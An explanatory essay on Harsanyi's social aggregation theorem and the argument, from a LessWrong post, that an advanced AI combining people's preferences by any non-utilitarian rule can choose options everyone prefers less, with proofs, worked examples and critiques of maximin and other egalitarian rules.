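# Risks of disaster when an advanced AI combines people's preferences by a non-utilitarian rule

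## What is the claim that a non-utilitarian AI risks disaster?

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one ranking or objective. Committees and governments do it whenever they vote, bargain or add up costs and benefits. An AI system that acts for many people must do it too, because they will disagree and the system can take only one course of action. Utilitarian rules work by assigning each outcome a number for each person, multiplying each person's numbers by a weight fixed in advance, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total on average. Some writers on AI safety hold that every other kind of rule is dangerous, because it can lead the AI to choose one option when everyone it acts for would prefer another available one.

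Mennen (2013) made this argument in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. A "Friendly AI", the forum's name for an advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity, would have to merge everyone's preferences into a single utility function. The straightforward method is to put people's utilities on a common scale and add them. Mennen noted that many people dislike this method, usually because of "utility monsters" (imagined beings who get far more utility from resources than anyone else does), but replied that any alternative can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone in the population.

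The argument rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace it to a pair of papers in which Harsanyi built a theory of social welfare on the decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) still treat it as the foundational result for collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. Researchers also use it in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell included it in a set of slides under the heading "One robot, many humans", and Russell (2019) added the condition that the humans share the same beliefs about the future. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that alignment researchers who argue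 for aggregating preferences usually rely on the theorem.

Mennen's version has three axioms:

- Every person, and the AI, is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.
- If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
- There is at least one pair of options, A and B, such that every person prefers A to B.

Together the axioms imply, by a short proof, that the AI maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities. The last axiom only ensures there is some unanimous preference for the AI to violate. Mennen thought this axiom almost always holds, because it fails only if people's interests are opposed in a very exact way, and even bitter enemies care about something besides thwarting each other. An edit to the post adds the assumption that the population and its preferences stay fixed. Otherwise people might gain by creating, destroying or altering other people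 to shift the sum in their favour.

Mennen wrote that if anything can go horribly wrong and the AI does not maximise such a sum, then "something will go horribly wrong". The theorem proves only that there is some pair of options on which the AI fails to share a preference that everybody else holds. It does not show whether the AI will ever face that pair, or how much people would lose if it did, so it does not support the word "will". A commenter under the post asked about both points.

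Mennen conceded that the AI might never face such a choice, though nobody could rely on that, and then offered another argument. Suppose the programmers add a patch: whenever one option is best in expectation for everyone, the AI takes it. It is hard to deny that the patch improves the AI. But the patched AI no longer satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the original AI was worse than an agent that is already irrational by their standard. This argument has force only for someone who thinks that breaking the axioms is a serious fault, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not. They argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality.

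### Preferences, lotteries and utility

To prefer A to B, in this literature, is to be disposed to choose A when both are available. That is why one can speak of an AI's preferences without crediting it with feelings. The options are usually lotteries, because an agent rarely knows what its action will lead to. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives the exact condition under which a person's preferences over lotteries are of the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) kind: there is a function *U*, with a number *U(x)* for every outcome *x*, such that the person prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* exactly when

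Σ *p(x)U(x)* > Σ *q(x)U(x)*.

Each side is an expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The numbers *U(x)* are the person's VNM utilities.

For example, a nurse named Ana might have to choose between keeping her present job and resigning to compete for a post abroad. If she resigned and failed, she would be unemployed. We can assign unemployment a utility of 0 and the post abroad a utility of 1. Ana would resign if her chance of success were above 80% and stay if it were lower. At exactly 80% she would have no preference, so her present job has a utility of 0.8. At a 90% chance, resigning has an expected utility of 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so she would resign.

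These numbers record only what risks Ana would take for which outcomes. If she had been undecided at even odds, her present job would have had a utility of 0.5 and the post abroad a utility of 1, but that would not mean the post would make her twice as happy or her life twice as good. She may think the post only a little better than her present job but enjoy taking chances, or think it much better but dread unemployment. The ratio also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The numbers 10, 15 and 20 describe the same preferences as 0, 0.5 and 1, but with them the post abroad has only a third more utility than the present job. Mennen warned that intuitions about how to distribute good things among people may be poor guides to distributing utility.

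A person's preferences fit the formula if they satisfy a handful of axioms. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The most important axiom for the argument about AI is independence. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both. Suppose Ana would rather keep her job than take the gamble at 70%, and then learns that her hospital may close next month, which would leave her out of work whatever she decides. The possible closure adds the same chance of unemployment to both options, so by independence she should still prefer to stay.

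Mennen's second axiom is the unanimity principle, which economists call the Pareto principle. It covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes, which creates a problem for rules that consider distribution. A gamble can be the better prospect for each person beforehand and still be certain to leave some of them much worse off than the others.

Here, "utilitarian" describes any rule that maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of VNM utilities, whatever people's preferences are about and whichever people count. As *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out, a group that obeys the VNM axioms can be expected to have a utility function, but it is surprising that the function has to be a linear sum of the members' utilities. This excludes, for instance, a sum of their logarithms. Whether such rules deserve the name "utilitarian" is disputed. The economist Amartya Sen regarded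 Harsanyi's results as "representation theorems" with little ethical content, because nothing in them connects VNM utility with well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the connection with a formal argument. The warning about AI concerns what people prefer, so it does not depend on who is right.

### Why the rule matters more for a powerful AI

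The "CEV" in Mennen's title is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A does not help him. Yudkowsky extends this idea to mistakes of value and to humanity as a whole. He proposes that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. As Tarleton (2010) describes it, programmers would build a system to discover which goals people would want on reflection, rather than write a particular moral theory into the AI.

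The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives two extreme examples. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. For cases in between, it needs a rule for combining preferences, and Yudkowsky only outlined one. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, confused preference of 60%, and blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about. He gave no formula, and later in the same text he doubted whether these provisions belonged in the initial design. Mennen's post is an attempt to say what the rule has to be.

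The argument also relies on extrapolation for its premise that people obey the VNM axioms. Real people do not, as commenters on the post objected. One reply was that their extrapolated selves presumably would, but this is a guess about how reflection would change people.

A committee can recover from a bad rule more easily than the AI in Mennen's argument could. If the rule yields a proposal that no member wants, somebody will point this out and the committee will drop it. If nobody does, the damage is limited to the committee's remit, and next year's members can reverse the decision. Mennen's AI pursues one objective across everything it controls, which may be a great deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the extreme case, a single powerful system that infers the preferences of all humans and optimises its best estimate of their total welfare. Mistakes may also be permanent. Yudkowsky warned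 that if programmers fixed for good the rules by which individual wishes interact, any error in those rules "would be enshrined forever". Even a mild rule can entrench itself. For example, a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove if removing it also requires a compromise.

The same writers also give reasons why an AI need not have these features. Yudkowsky wanted the first rule to be replaceable, with the AI free to rewrite it or shut itself down if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that. He also wanted nobody to start such a system irrevocably before verifying that it worked. Arbital advises against making such a system anyone's first advanced AI and recommends beginning with one for limited tasks. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which under certain assumptions gives them a reason to let people switch them off.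 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone able to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially would have the incentive to do so. They favour many systems, each under norms that the people affected have negotiated. The closer actual AI comes to these designs, the easier it would be for people to correct a bad aggregation rule, as they can a bad committee rule, though it would still do harm.

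### Three kinds of disaster

Arguments about AI and aggregation use "disaster" and similar words for three different things.

*Unanimous harm* is a choice that every affected person considers worse than another available option. Harsanyi's theorem applies only to this kind of harm, and it does not measure the loss, which may be enormous or trivial. A utilitarian rule with positive weights avoids unanimous harm if the AI estimates people's utilities correctly, because an option that is better for every person has a higher weighted sum.

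A *neglected loss* is a huge loss for many people that counts for little or nothing under the rule. If 51 people out of 100 vote for a small convenience that makes the other 49 lose their homes, a majority rule approves it. The harm is not unanimous, since the 51 are content. Bargaining can have the same result, as a 2023 note in Arbital's account shows. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as the best future is good, and negotiations start from a lottery that makes one random person dictator. For an ordinary person, that lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, where 1 is the best future and 0 is getting nothing. Everyone else would therefore rather give up the whole future than hold the lottery, so the 1% can demand that future in exchange for doing no harm. Everyone gains relative to the lottery, but the good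 future that 99% of people might have had is not counted.

A *ruinous sequence* consists of steps that are each acceptable under the rule and that together leave everyone worse off than at the start. Three neighbours have a site that can hold a large park, a small park, a library or a pool. These are their rankings, from best to worst:

| Neighbour | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ben | large park, small park, pool, library |
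| Carla | library, large park, small park, pool |
| Dev | pool, library, large park, small park |

An AI that makes any change a majority supports starts with the large park. It switches to the library because Carla and Dev prefer it to the large park, then to the pool because Ben and Dev prefer it to the library, and then to the small park because Ben and Carla prefer it to the pool. The neighbours end up with the small park, although all of them prefer the large one.

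### Three ways to leave the utilitarian form

Anyone who wants a non-utilitarian rule has to reject at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and the disaster they risk depends largely on which one they reject.

One way for an AI to be non-utilitarian is to drop unanimity under risk. The AI still maximises an expected value, but before averaging, it scores each final outcome partly by a concern of its own, such as a penalty for inequality. It will then turn down some gambles that everyone wants to take, which is unanimous harm. Mennen's post criticises this design in particular, since many people would like to add a term for equality to a sum of utilities.

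Another option is to keep unanimity and drop the independence axiom for the AI. Such an AI can work out each person's expected utility first and then consider how fairly those expectations are distributed. If two people need the same indivisible medicine, for example, the AI prefers tossing a coin to giving it outright to either. No maximiser of expected utility can have this preference, because a lottery is never worth more than its best outcome. But after the toss, the reason for preferring the coin seems to apply again, and a system whose preferences shift as events unfold may be led into a ruinous sequence of choices. Mennen suspected that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain over each decision, belongs here too. Mennen guessed that the parliament as a whole would break the VNM axioms even if every delegate obeyed them.

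An AI could also use only rankings and votes, without utilities. People can say which of two options they prefer far more easily than they can state the odds at which they would gamble on them. With rankings, the AI also doesn't have to compare one person's utility with another's, a problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think no utility theory can solve by itself. But a ranking looks the same whether a person stands to lose an afternoon or a home, so this method neglects the size of people's losses. Majority voting on pairs of options can also produce the kind of sequence in which the neighbours lost their large park.

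## Why does respect for unanimous preference lead to a weighted sum?

Harsanyi began his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by conceding that critics had discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with a "social welfare function", whose mathematical form people could choose to suit their own values. Harsanyi's theorem shows that little of that freedom remains once the options include lotteries.

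Take a fixed list of *n* people and a finite set of outcomes, and assume three things:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, so person *i* has a VNM utility *uᵢ(x)* for every outcome *x*.
- The AI's preferences satisfy them too, so it has a VNM utility *v(x)*.
- Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI is indifferent between them.

Then there are numbers *c₁*, …, *cₙ* and *d* such that, for every outcome *x*,

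*v(x)* = *c₁u₁(x)* + … + *cₙuₙ(x)* + *d*.

The numbers *c₁* to *cₙ* are the weights, and *d* doesn't affect any choice. Everyone, including the AI, uses the same probabilities. Harsanyi's third condition is about indifference, while Mennen's unanimity axiom is about strict preference. Mennen's axioms still imply Harsanyi's condition, as shown below.

### Two grants

The three conditions lead to a sum even though none of them involves addition. An example shows why. Eva and Farid have each applied for a grant, and each cares only about their own application.

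| Outcome | Eva's utility | Farid's utility | AI's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: neither gets a grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P: only Eva does | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q: only Farid does | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R: both do | 1 | 1 | ? |

The AI could toss a coin between R and N, so that both applicants succeed or both fail. Or it could toss a coin between P and Q, so that exactly one succeeds. Eva has a 50% chance of a grant either way, and so does Farid. Both are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, so the AI must be indifferent too. To the AI, the toss between P and Q is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The toss between R and N is worth half as much as R. So R must be worth 2, the sum of what P and Q are worth.

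*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) bases its whole explanation of the theorem on a comparison of this kind, with fruit instead of grants. The unanimity condition links benefits people receive together to benefits they receive separately at equal odds. The addition comes from the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, which expected utility also follows.

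### The proof

The general argument has four steps.

1. *Turn each lottery into a list.* For a lottery *p*, let *Uᵢ(p)* be person *i*'s expected utility, and let *U(p)* be the list (*U₁(p)*, …, *Uₙ(p)*). The toss between R and N has the list (0.5, 0.5), and so does the toss between P and Q.

2. *The AI's expected utility depends only on the list.* If two lotteries have the same list, every person is indifferent between them, so the AI is too. Its expected utility *V(p)* therefore equals *F(U(p))* for some function *F*. Anything else about the lottery, such as whether Eva's good luck coincides with Farid's, has no effect.

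3. *F respects mixing.* Let *r* be a lottery that yields *p* with probability *t* and *q* otherwise. Each person's expected utility from *r* is *t* times that from *p* plus (1 − *t*) times that from *q*, and the same holds for the AI. So for any two lists *a* and *b* that lotteries can produce, *F(ta + (1 − t)b)* = *tF(a)* + (1 − *t*)*F(b)*.

4. *A function that respects mixing is a weighted sum plus a constant.* Choose the zero points so that some outcome has the list (0, …, 0) and is worth 0 to the AI. Now take any list *a* = (*a₁*, …, *aₙ*). One lottery picks a person at random and gives that person their entry in *a* while everybody else gets 0. Another produces the whole list *a* with probability 1/*n* and zeros otherwise. Both have the list *a*/*n*, so the AI values them equally. By step 3, the lottery that picks one person is worth 1/*n* times the sum of the values of the one-person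 gains, and the lottery over the whole list is worth *F(a)*/*n*. So *F(a)* is the sum of the values of the one-person gains. Mixing also makes each of these values proportional to the gain, since half the chance of a gain is worth half as much. The value of person *i*'s gain is therefore *cᵢaᵢ*, which gives the formula.

Step 4 assumes that the outcomes include ones in which one person gains and nobody else is affected. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, that different people's outcomes can be freely recombined. He did not state it until 1992, nine years after the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed it out. The theorem holds without the assumption, but the proof then needs more linear algebra and the weights may not be unique. For instance, if Eva and Farid had exactly the same preferences, only the sum of their weights would matter.

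### A bonus for equality

Suppose the AI values R at 2.5 instead of 2, adding 0.5 because R treats the applicants equally. The toss between R and N is then worth 1.25 to the AI, while the toss between P and Q is still worth 1. The AI therefore prefers the first toss even though the applicants are indifferent between the two, which breaks Harsanyi's third condition.

If the chance of R falls from 50% to 45%, with N otherwise, the lottery is worth 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.125 to the AI, so the AI still prefers it to the toss between P and Q. But each applicant's expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so both would rather have the toss.

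The AI makes the same mistake whenever the chance of R is between 40% and 50%, so this bonus can reduce each applicant's expected utility by almost a fifth. A larger bonus can do more harm. If the AI valued R at 10, it would choose an 11% chance of two grants over the toss. Valuing R at less than 2 causes the opposite mistake. At 1.5, the AI would value a 60% chance of two grants at only 0.9 and turn it down, although both applicants would want it.

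A penalty for inequality has the same effect as a bonus for equality. If an AI adds up the two applicants' utilities and subtracts 0.2 when only one succeeds, it values N, P, Q and R at 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 2. Multiplying all four values by 1.25 doesn't change the preferences they describe, and it gives 0, 1, 1 and 2.5, which are the plain sums with a bonus of 0.5 when both applicants succeed.

### From strict preference to indifference

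Mennen's argument for the general case uses the same trick of altering a lottery slightly. Let A and B be any two options between which everyone is indifferent. By Mennen's third axiom, there are also options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Mix a small probability ε of C into A, and the same probability of D into B. Every person now strictly prefers the mixture containing A, so by the unanimity principle the AI must prefer it too:

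(1 − ε)*V(A)* + ε*V(C)* > (1 − ε)*V(B)* + ε*V(D)*.

This must hold for every positive ε, and the terms with C and D vanish as ε approaches zero, so *V(A)* cannot be less than *V(B)*. Likewise, mixing C into B and D into A shows that *V(B)* cannot be less than *V(A)*. The two values are therefore equal, and the AI is indifferent between A and B.

Mennen conceded that it would do no harm for the AI to weakly prefer A to B when nobody else cares. This is true if the preference only breaks ties, but a VNM utility function cannot contain a pure tie-breaker. Any difference between *V(A)* and *V(B)*, however small, outweighs some small enough chance of getting C instead of D, and then the AI goes against everyone. A designer could add a tie-breaking rule outside the utility function. The resulting AI would violate continuity, one of the VNM axioms, but nobody would be worse off. The size of the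 AI's private preference also matters, because a slight one outweighs only a slight chance of C.

### What the weights can be

The theorem as Harsanyi stated it does not require the weights to be positive. An AI that tried to minimise everybody's utility would satisfy the indifference condition. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, explain that negative weights can appear because the indifference condition alone allows the group's preference to be the opposite of everyone's. Stronger versions of the unanimity principle restrict the weights further, as the table shows.

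| What the AI must do | Weights | An AI that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Be indifferent if everyone is | Any sign, or all zero | One that works against everybody |
| Prefer A if everyone prefers A, where at least one such pair exists | None negative, not all zero | One that serves a single person |
| Prefer A if someone prefers A and nobody prefers B | All positive | One that counts one person a million times as much as anyone else |

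Strict unanimity excludes negative weights. If Eva has a weight of −1 and Farid a weight of 1, a change that raises Eva's utility by 1 and Farid's by 0.1 is better for both but lowers the AI's total by 0.9. Weights of zero are allowed. If everyone prefers A to B, then so does the one person whom a dictator's AI serves, so that AI never violates Mennen's second axiom. The same is true of an AI that serves a company's shareholders or the citizens of one country. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out AI that serves a few people at the expense of the rest, and ruling it out requires a further principle.

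Positive weights can still differ enormously, but their size is meaningful only once someone fixes the scale of each person's utilities. For instance, multiplying all of Eva's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the AI's choices unchanged. One can therefore build the weights into the scales and write the result as a plain sum. Although Harsanyi could write his conclusion this way, Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

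Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem provides a way to compare one person's utility with another's. The philosopher John Broome thinks that its conclusion shows how to make these comparisons, according to Nebel's comment on an online essay about the theorem. On this view, we decide how large two people's benefits are when we judge which benefit counts for more. Harsanyi claimed only that a rational and impartial person must act as if they made such comparisons, much as a rational gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that the theorem neither assumes comparisons between people nor yields them. In the case of the grants, the AI's "comparison" between Eva and Farid consists of valuing P and Q equally. We chose those numbers for the table ourselves, and the theorem would have allowed any other positive pair.

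If well-being is comparable between people, a principle of impartiality can be added, requiring the AI to rank two outcomes equally when they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this principle and Harsanyi's conditions together put everyone on a single utility scale with equal weights. But impartiality is an extra moral assumption, and applying it to real people means deciding when two of them are equally well off.

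The theorem requires the AI to trade one person's utility against another's at a constant rate, however well off the two people are and however many others have already gained. If a million people with equal weights each stand to gain one unit, their gains together count a million times as much as one person's. The theorem excludes egalitarian rules and the Nash product because they let this rate vary.

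### Who counts as a person

The list of people is an input to the theorem, so the theorem cannot settle whether the list should include children, animals or people not yet born. The proof works even if the members of the list are not people. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof and explains why the theorem is of interest in AI theory and ethics. In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they decide, it bears on how the goals of a composite agent relate to the goals of the agents within it. It also bears on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one does not know which moral theory is correct, where moral theories take the place of people. The unanimity principle then requires an AI to prefer A to B whenever every theory it takes seriously ranks A above B, and the weights have to reflect both how credible each theory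 is and how its scale compares with the others.

The theorem does not fully depend on every person having a definite utility function. Kurata and Nakamura consider people who are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions, considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees, and reserves judgment when the functions conflict. The AI may also have a set of functions. Other economists had already shown that, under the usual unanimity principle, every function in the AI's set must be a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. But the AI's set may leave out many of the possible sums, so the AI may reserve judgment far less often than the people it acts for.

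To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if no person considers A at least as good as B, the AI must not either. They prove that the AI must then include some weighted sum for every combination of functions, provided that all the functions agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes. The result helps Mennen's argument a little, since people often cannot say which of two gambles they prefer. It does not help with people whose choices violate the independence axiom, because each function in a person's set still ranks lotteries by expected utility.

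### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought he had given an argument for utilitarianism in the moral sense, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that VNM utility may not be proportional to well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with people whose VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. If two of them have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to √5 + √5, about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the total is √10, about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 units in both cases, so a classical utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. Ranking outcomes by the sum of VNM utilities puts the equal split first. Although this rule has a utilitarian form, it therefore agrees with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its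 recipient is.

Harsanyi and Sen argued about this in print but engaged little with each other's arguments. In the passages that Greaves quotes, Sen grants that VNM utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty but denies that we must use them whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi answered that Sen would then choose the same policies as a utilitarian while rejecting the label, which he called a "camouflage operation". Sen also imagined a conversation in which one speaker complains that he cannot relate the other's welfare numbers to observed behaviour, and the other replies that they come from introspection.

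Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen had different views of what gives a word its meaning. Harsanyi's replies make sense if a quantity has to come with a procedure for measuring it, as choices between lotteries provide for VNM utility, while Sen's make sense if we can grasp a quantity such as well-being by intuition alone. She thinks neither view is right. Physicists cannot measure mass without relying on other theoretical notions such as force, yet "mass" has a meaning. And someone may feel strongly that there is an answer to whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word with no other use, but that feeling does not mean there is one.

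Greaves herself proposes that "well-being" had no definite unit before decision theory supplied one. She compares it with a team moving cubic boxes through doorways of different widths. Everyone can tell which boxes are bigger, but if someone asks whether a box twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide, "twice as big" could refer to the side, the face or the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. If "well-being" was indefinite in the same way, Harsanyi was entitled to fix its unit by VNM utility, and his theorem then supports weighted utilitarianism with well-being measured in that unit. On this view, Sen and Weymark were asking for a link to an independent quantity that "well-being" did not definitely refer to. For the same reason, she rejects Fleurbaey and Mongin's formal defence of Harsanyi, which introduces an independent measure of well-being and then ties VNM utility to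 it.

This defence fails if some other unit of well-being is the right one, and there are several candidates. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method from health economics that measures how many years in one condition are as good as one year in another. It assumes that the well-being of a life is the sum of the well-being of its years, which rules out diminishing returns from a longer life. A related method measures how many people's small benefits are as good as one person's large benefit. It assumes that well-being adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove. Both assumptions are questionable, but Harsanyi's measure depends on a questionable one too. If VNM utility measures well-being, staking all one's well-being on an even chance of doubling it is never unreasonable on grounds of self-interest. Broome considers this implausible at first sight, though he is sympathetic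 to using VNM utility as the measure. Greaves calls her own conclusion tentative, and that seems right.

The dispute matters for what a utilitarian AI would do. Suppose Eva and Farid can each receive no money, one share or two shares, and each share does either of them the same amount of good. Eva hates risk, and her utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1. Farid is neutral about risk, and his are 0, 0.5 and 1. An AI that has three shares to hand out and weights their utilities equally gives one to Eva and two to Farid, for a total of 1.9. The opposite division would total only 1.5. Farid gets twice as much money as Eva only because she dislikes risk. This division ignores no unanimous preference, but someone who wanted the AI to promote welfare could reasonably object to it.

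### Does equality matter only because people dislike risk?

Mennen went further in the post, arguing that equality is good only because people are risk-averse. On this view, a separate term for equality would be a mistake because people's utility functions already account for their risk aversion.

Attitudes to risk and to inequality in well-being are connected. Someone whose VNM utility is the square root of their well-being is indifferent between 2.5 units for certain and an even chance of 10 or nothing, because √2.5 is half of √10. An AI that adds up the utilities of two such people is indifferent between giving them 2.5 units each and giving 10 to one and nothing to the other. So it would give up half of the total well-being to achieve equality, the same proportion of expected well-being that either person would give up to avoid the gamble. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if everyone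 has the same utility function, then under Harsanyi's conditions and impartiality, the right attitude to inequality in well-being matches the right attitude to risk in well-being. An AI that adds a further bonus for equality will make the kind of choice that Eva and Farid would both reject.

The same reasoning can favour inequality. If two people enjoyed risk, so that each person's utility was the square of their well-being, giving 10 units of well-being to one and none to the other would produce a total utility of 100, while giving 5 units to each would produce only 50. On Mennen's account, equality between such people would be bad. Also, a match between caution about risk and concern for the worse off does not show which explains the other. A prioritarian can say that helping the worse off matters more for its own sake, and that a prudent person should be equally cautious on their own behalf.

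Equality can also matter independently of risk, because people may have preferences about it. Suppose Eva and Farid each dislike being the only one to succeed, so that a grant is worth 0.8 to its recipient if the other applicant fails and 1 if both succeed. Adding up their utilities gives 0 for N, 0.8 for P, 0.8 for Q and 2 for R. The AI that penalised inequality used these same values and so preferred a 45% chance of R to the toss between P and Q. This time its preference is right, because both applicants share it. The 45% chance of R gives each of them an expected utility of 0.45, while the toss gives each only 0.4. The theorem therefore allows a utility function that favours equality, provided that this concern comes from the people the AI serves and the AI adds none of its own.

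People who value equality for its own sake will not accept that restriction. As Greaves notes, they have a principled reason to reject the unanimity principle for gambles that are certain to end in inequality. Mennen's claim assumes that principle, so it cannot persuade them to give up that view. The theorem can still be used to press them to say how much expected utility they would let everyone lose for a more equal result.

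## How can a concern for equality make an AI choose what everyone thinks worse?

The equality bonus for Eva and Farid could cost each of them almost a fifth of their expected utility. Some better-known egalitarian rules can cost people nearly everything. They are ex post rules: the AI scores each final outcome by how well off everyone is in it, and then averages the scores over the outcomes. If *W* is the score, the AI's value for a lottery *p* is

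*V(p)* = Σ *p(x)W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x))*.

Since this is an expected value, Harsanyi's theorem applies, and the AI can respect unanimity in every choice between lotteries only if *W* amounts to a weighted sum of people's utilities, which egalitarian scores do not. Egalitarian scores also require utilities that are comparable between people, because otherwise "the worst-off person" has no meaning. The examples below therefore assume a common scale.

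A concern for equality makes an AI choose what everyone thinks worse only when the choice involves risk. Suppose the outcomes are certain, and everyone is better off in outcome *x* than in outcome *y*. The worst-off person in *x* has more than the same person has in *y*, and therefore more than the worst-off person in *y*. So maximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, ranks *x* above *y*. Ranking outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities gives the same result, because every term is larger in *x*.

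Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, make this an elementary test for systems that automatically share out road space, water or electricity. They consider maximin appropriate when the designer can tell who is worse off but not by how much. In one of their examples, a power grid cannot take all the electricity that households' solar panels produce, and maximin keeps the largest cut to any household as small as possible. If the engineers know what each option leads to, maximin never picks one that is worse for every household than another available option.

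### Maximin and the death of everyone

Suppose an AI acts for 1,000 people, each with a utility of 1 if they survive and 0 if they die. It has two ways to respond to a disaster. Under the first, ten people chosen by lot will certainly die. Under the second, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 die and a 1% chance that nobody does.

A maximin AI values the first response at 0, because the worst-off person has a utility of 0 whichever ten people die. It values the second at 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so it chooses the second. This choice raises each person's risk of death from 1% to 99% and expected deaths from 10 to 990. The AI would choose the same way if the chance that everyone survives were one in a billion.

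Leximin, a common refinement of maximin, breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on, but it doesn't help here. The economist Marc Fleurbaey describes an ex post version in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010. For each position from the bottom, the AI averages the utility of whoever occupies that position across the possible outcomes. It then compares the options' averages, starting with the lowest. The lowest average is 0 for the ten deaths and 0.01 for the gamble, so the AI chooses the gamble without comparing the second-lowest.

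### Caution on other people's behalf

Adding the square roots of people's utilities is a milder rule than maximin, since it still gives some weight to people who are well off. But an AI using this rule for 100 people might have to choose between giving each of them a utility of 0.02 and holding a fair draw in which one person gets 100 and the other 99 get nothing. The first option scores 100 × √0.02, about 14.1, and the draw scores √100 = 10. So the AI gives everyone 0.02, although each person's expected utility from the draw is 1, fifty times as much.

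The AI would choose any equal share above 0.01 over the draw, and the gap widens with the number of people. With a million people and a prize of a million, each person would still expect 1 from the draw, but the AI would choose any equal share above one millionth.

Equality explains only part of this choice. Suppose the draw is replaced by a gamble with a 1% chance that everyone gets 100 and a 99% chance that everyone gets nothing. Neither outcome is unequal, yet the gamble scores 0.01 × 100 × 10 = 10, the same as the draw, and the AI still prefers 0.02 for each person. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an additive score depends on each person's own prospects, but not on whether people win together or separately. In effect, the AI replaces everyone's attitude to risk with a more cautious one. Fleurbaey calls this violation of unanimity "extreme and hard to justify".

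His remedy is to score each outcome by its "equally distributed equivalent", the level of utility that would be exactly as good as that outcome if everybody had it. With the square-root rule, the AI averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. The shared gamble is now worth 1% of 100, or 1, which is also its value to each person, so the AI accepts it over 0.02 for each. The draw is worth (10/100)² = 0.01, which is less than 0.02, so the AI still rejects it.

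Fleurbaey proves that scores of this form follow from three requirements. The AI must not rank one option below another that is worse in every state of the world. It must follow people's unanimous preference when nothing is uncertain, and when everyone has the same utility as everyone else in every state.

The remedy has a drawback, because the repaired AI values the shared gamble a hundred times as highly as the draw, even though each person has a 1% chance of 100 in both. It would prefer the shared gamble even if its chance of success were only 0.02%, which would give everyone a fiftieth of the chance they have in the draw. Maximin already has the form that Fleurbaey recommends, since the worst-off person has 2 when everyone has 2. His requirements therefore do not prevent the choice that puts a thousand lives at risk to avoid ten deaths.

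### Levelling down

Another way to build in equality is to take the average utility and subtract a measure of how much people's utilities differ. Suppose the measure is the standard deviation. If a share *s* of the population survives, with utilities of 1 and 0 as before, the average is *s*, the standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)), and the score is

*W* = *s* − √(*s*(1 − *s*)).

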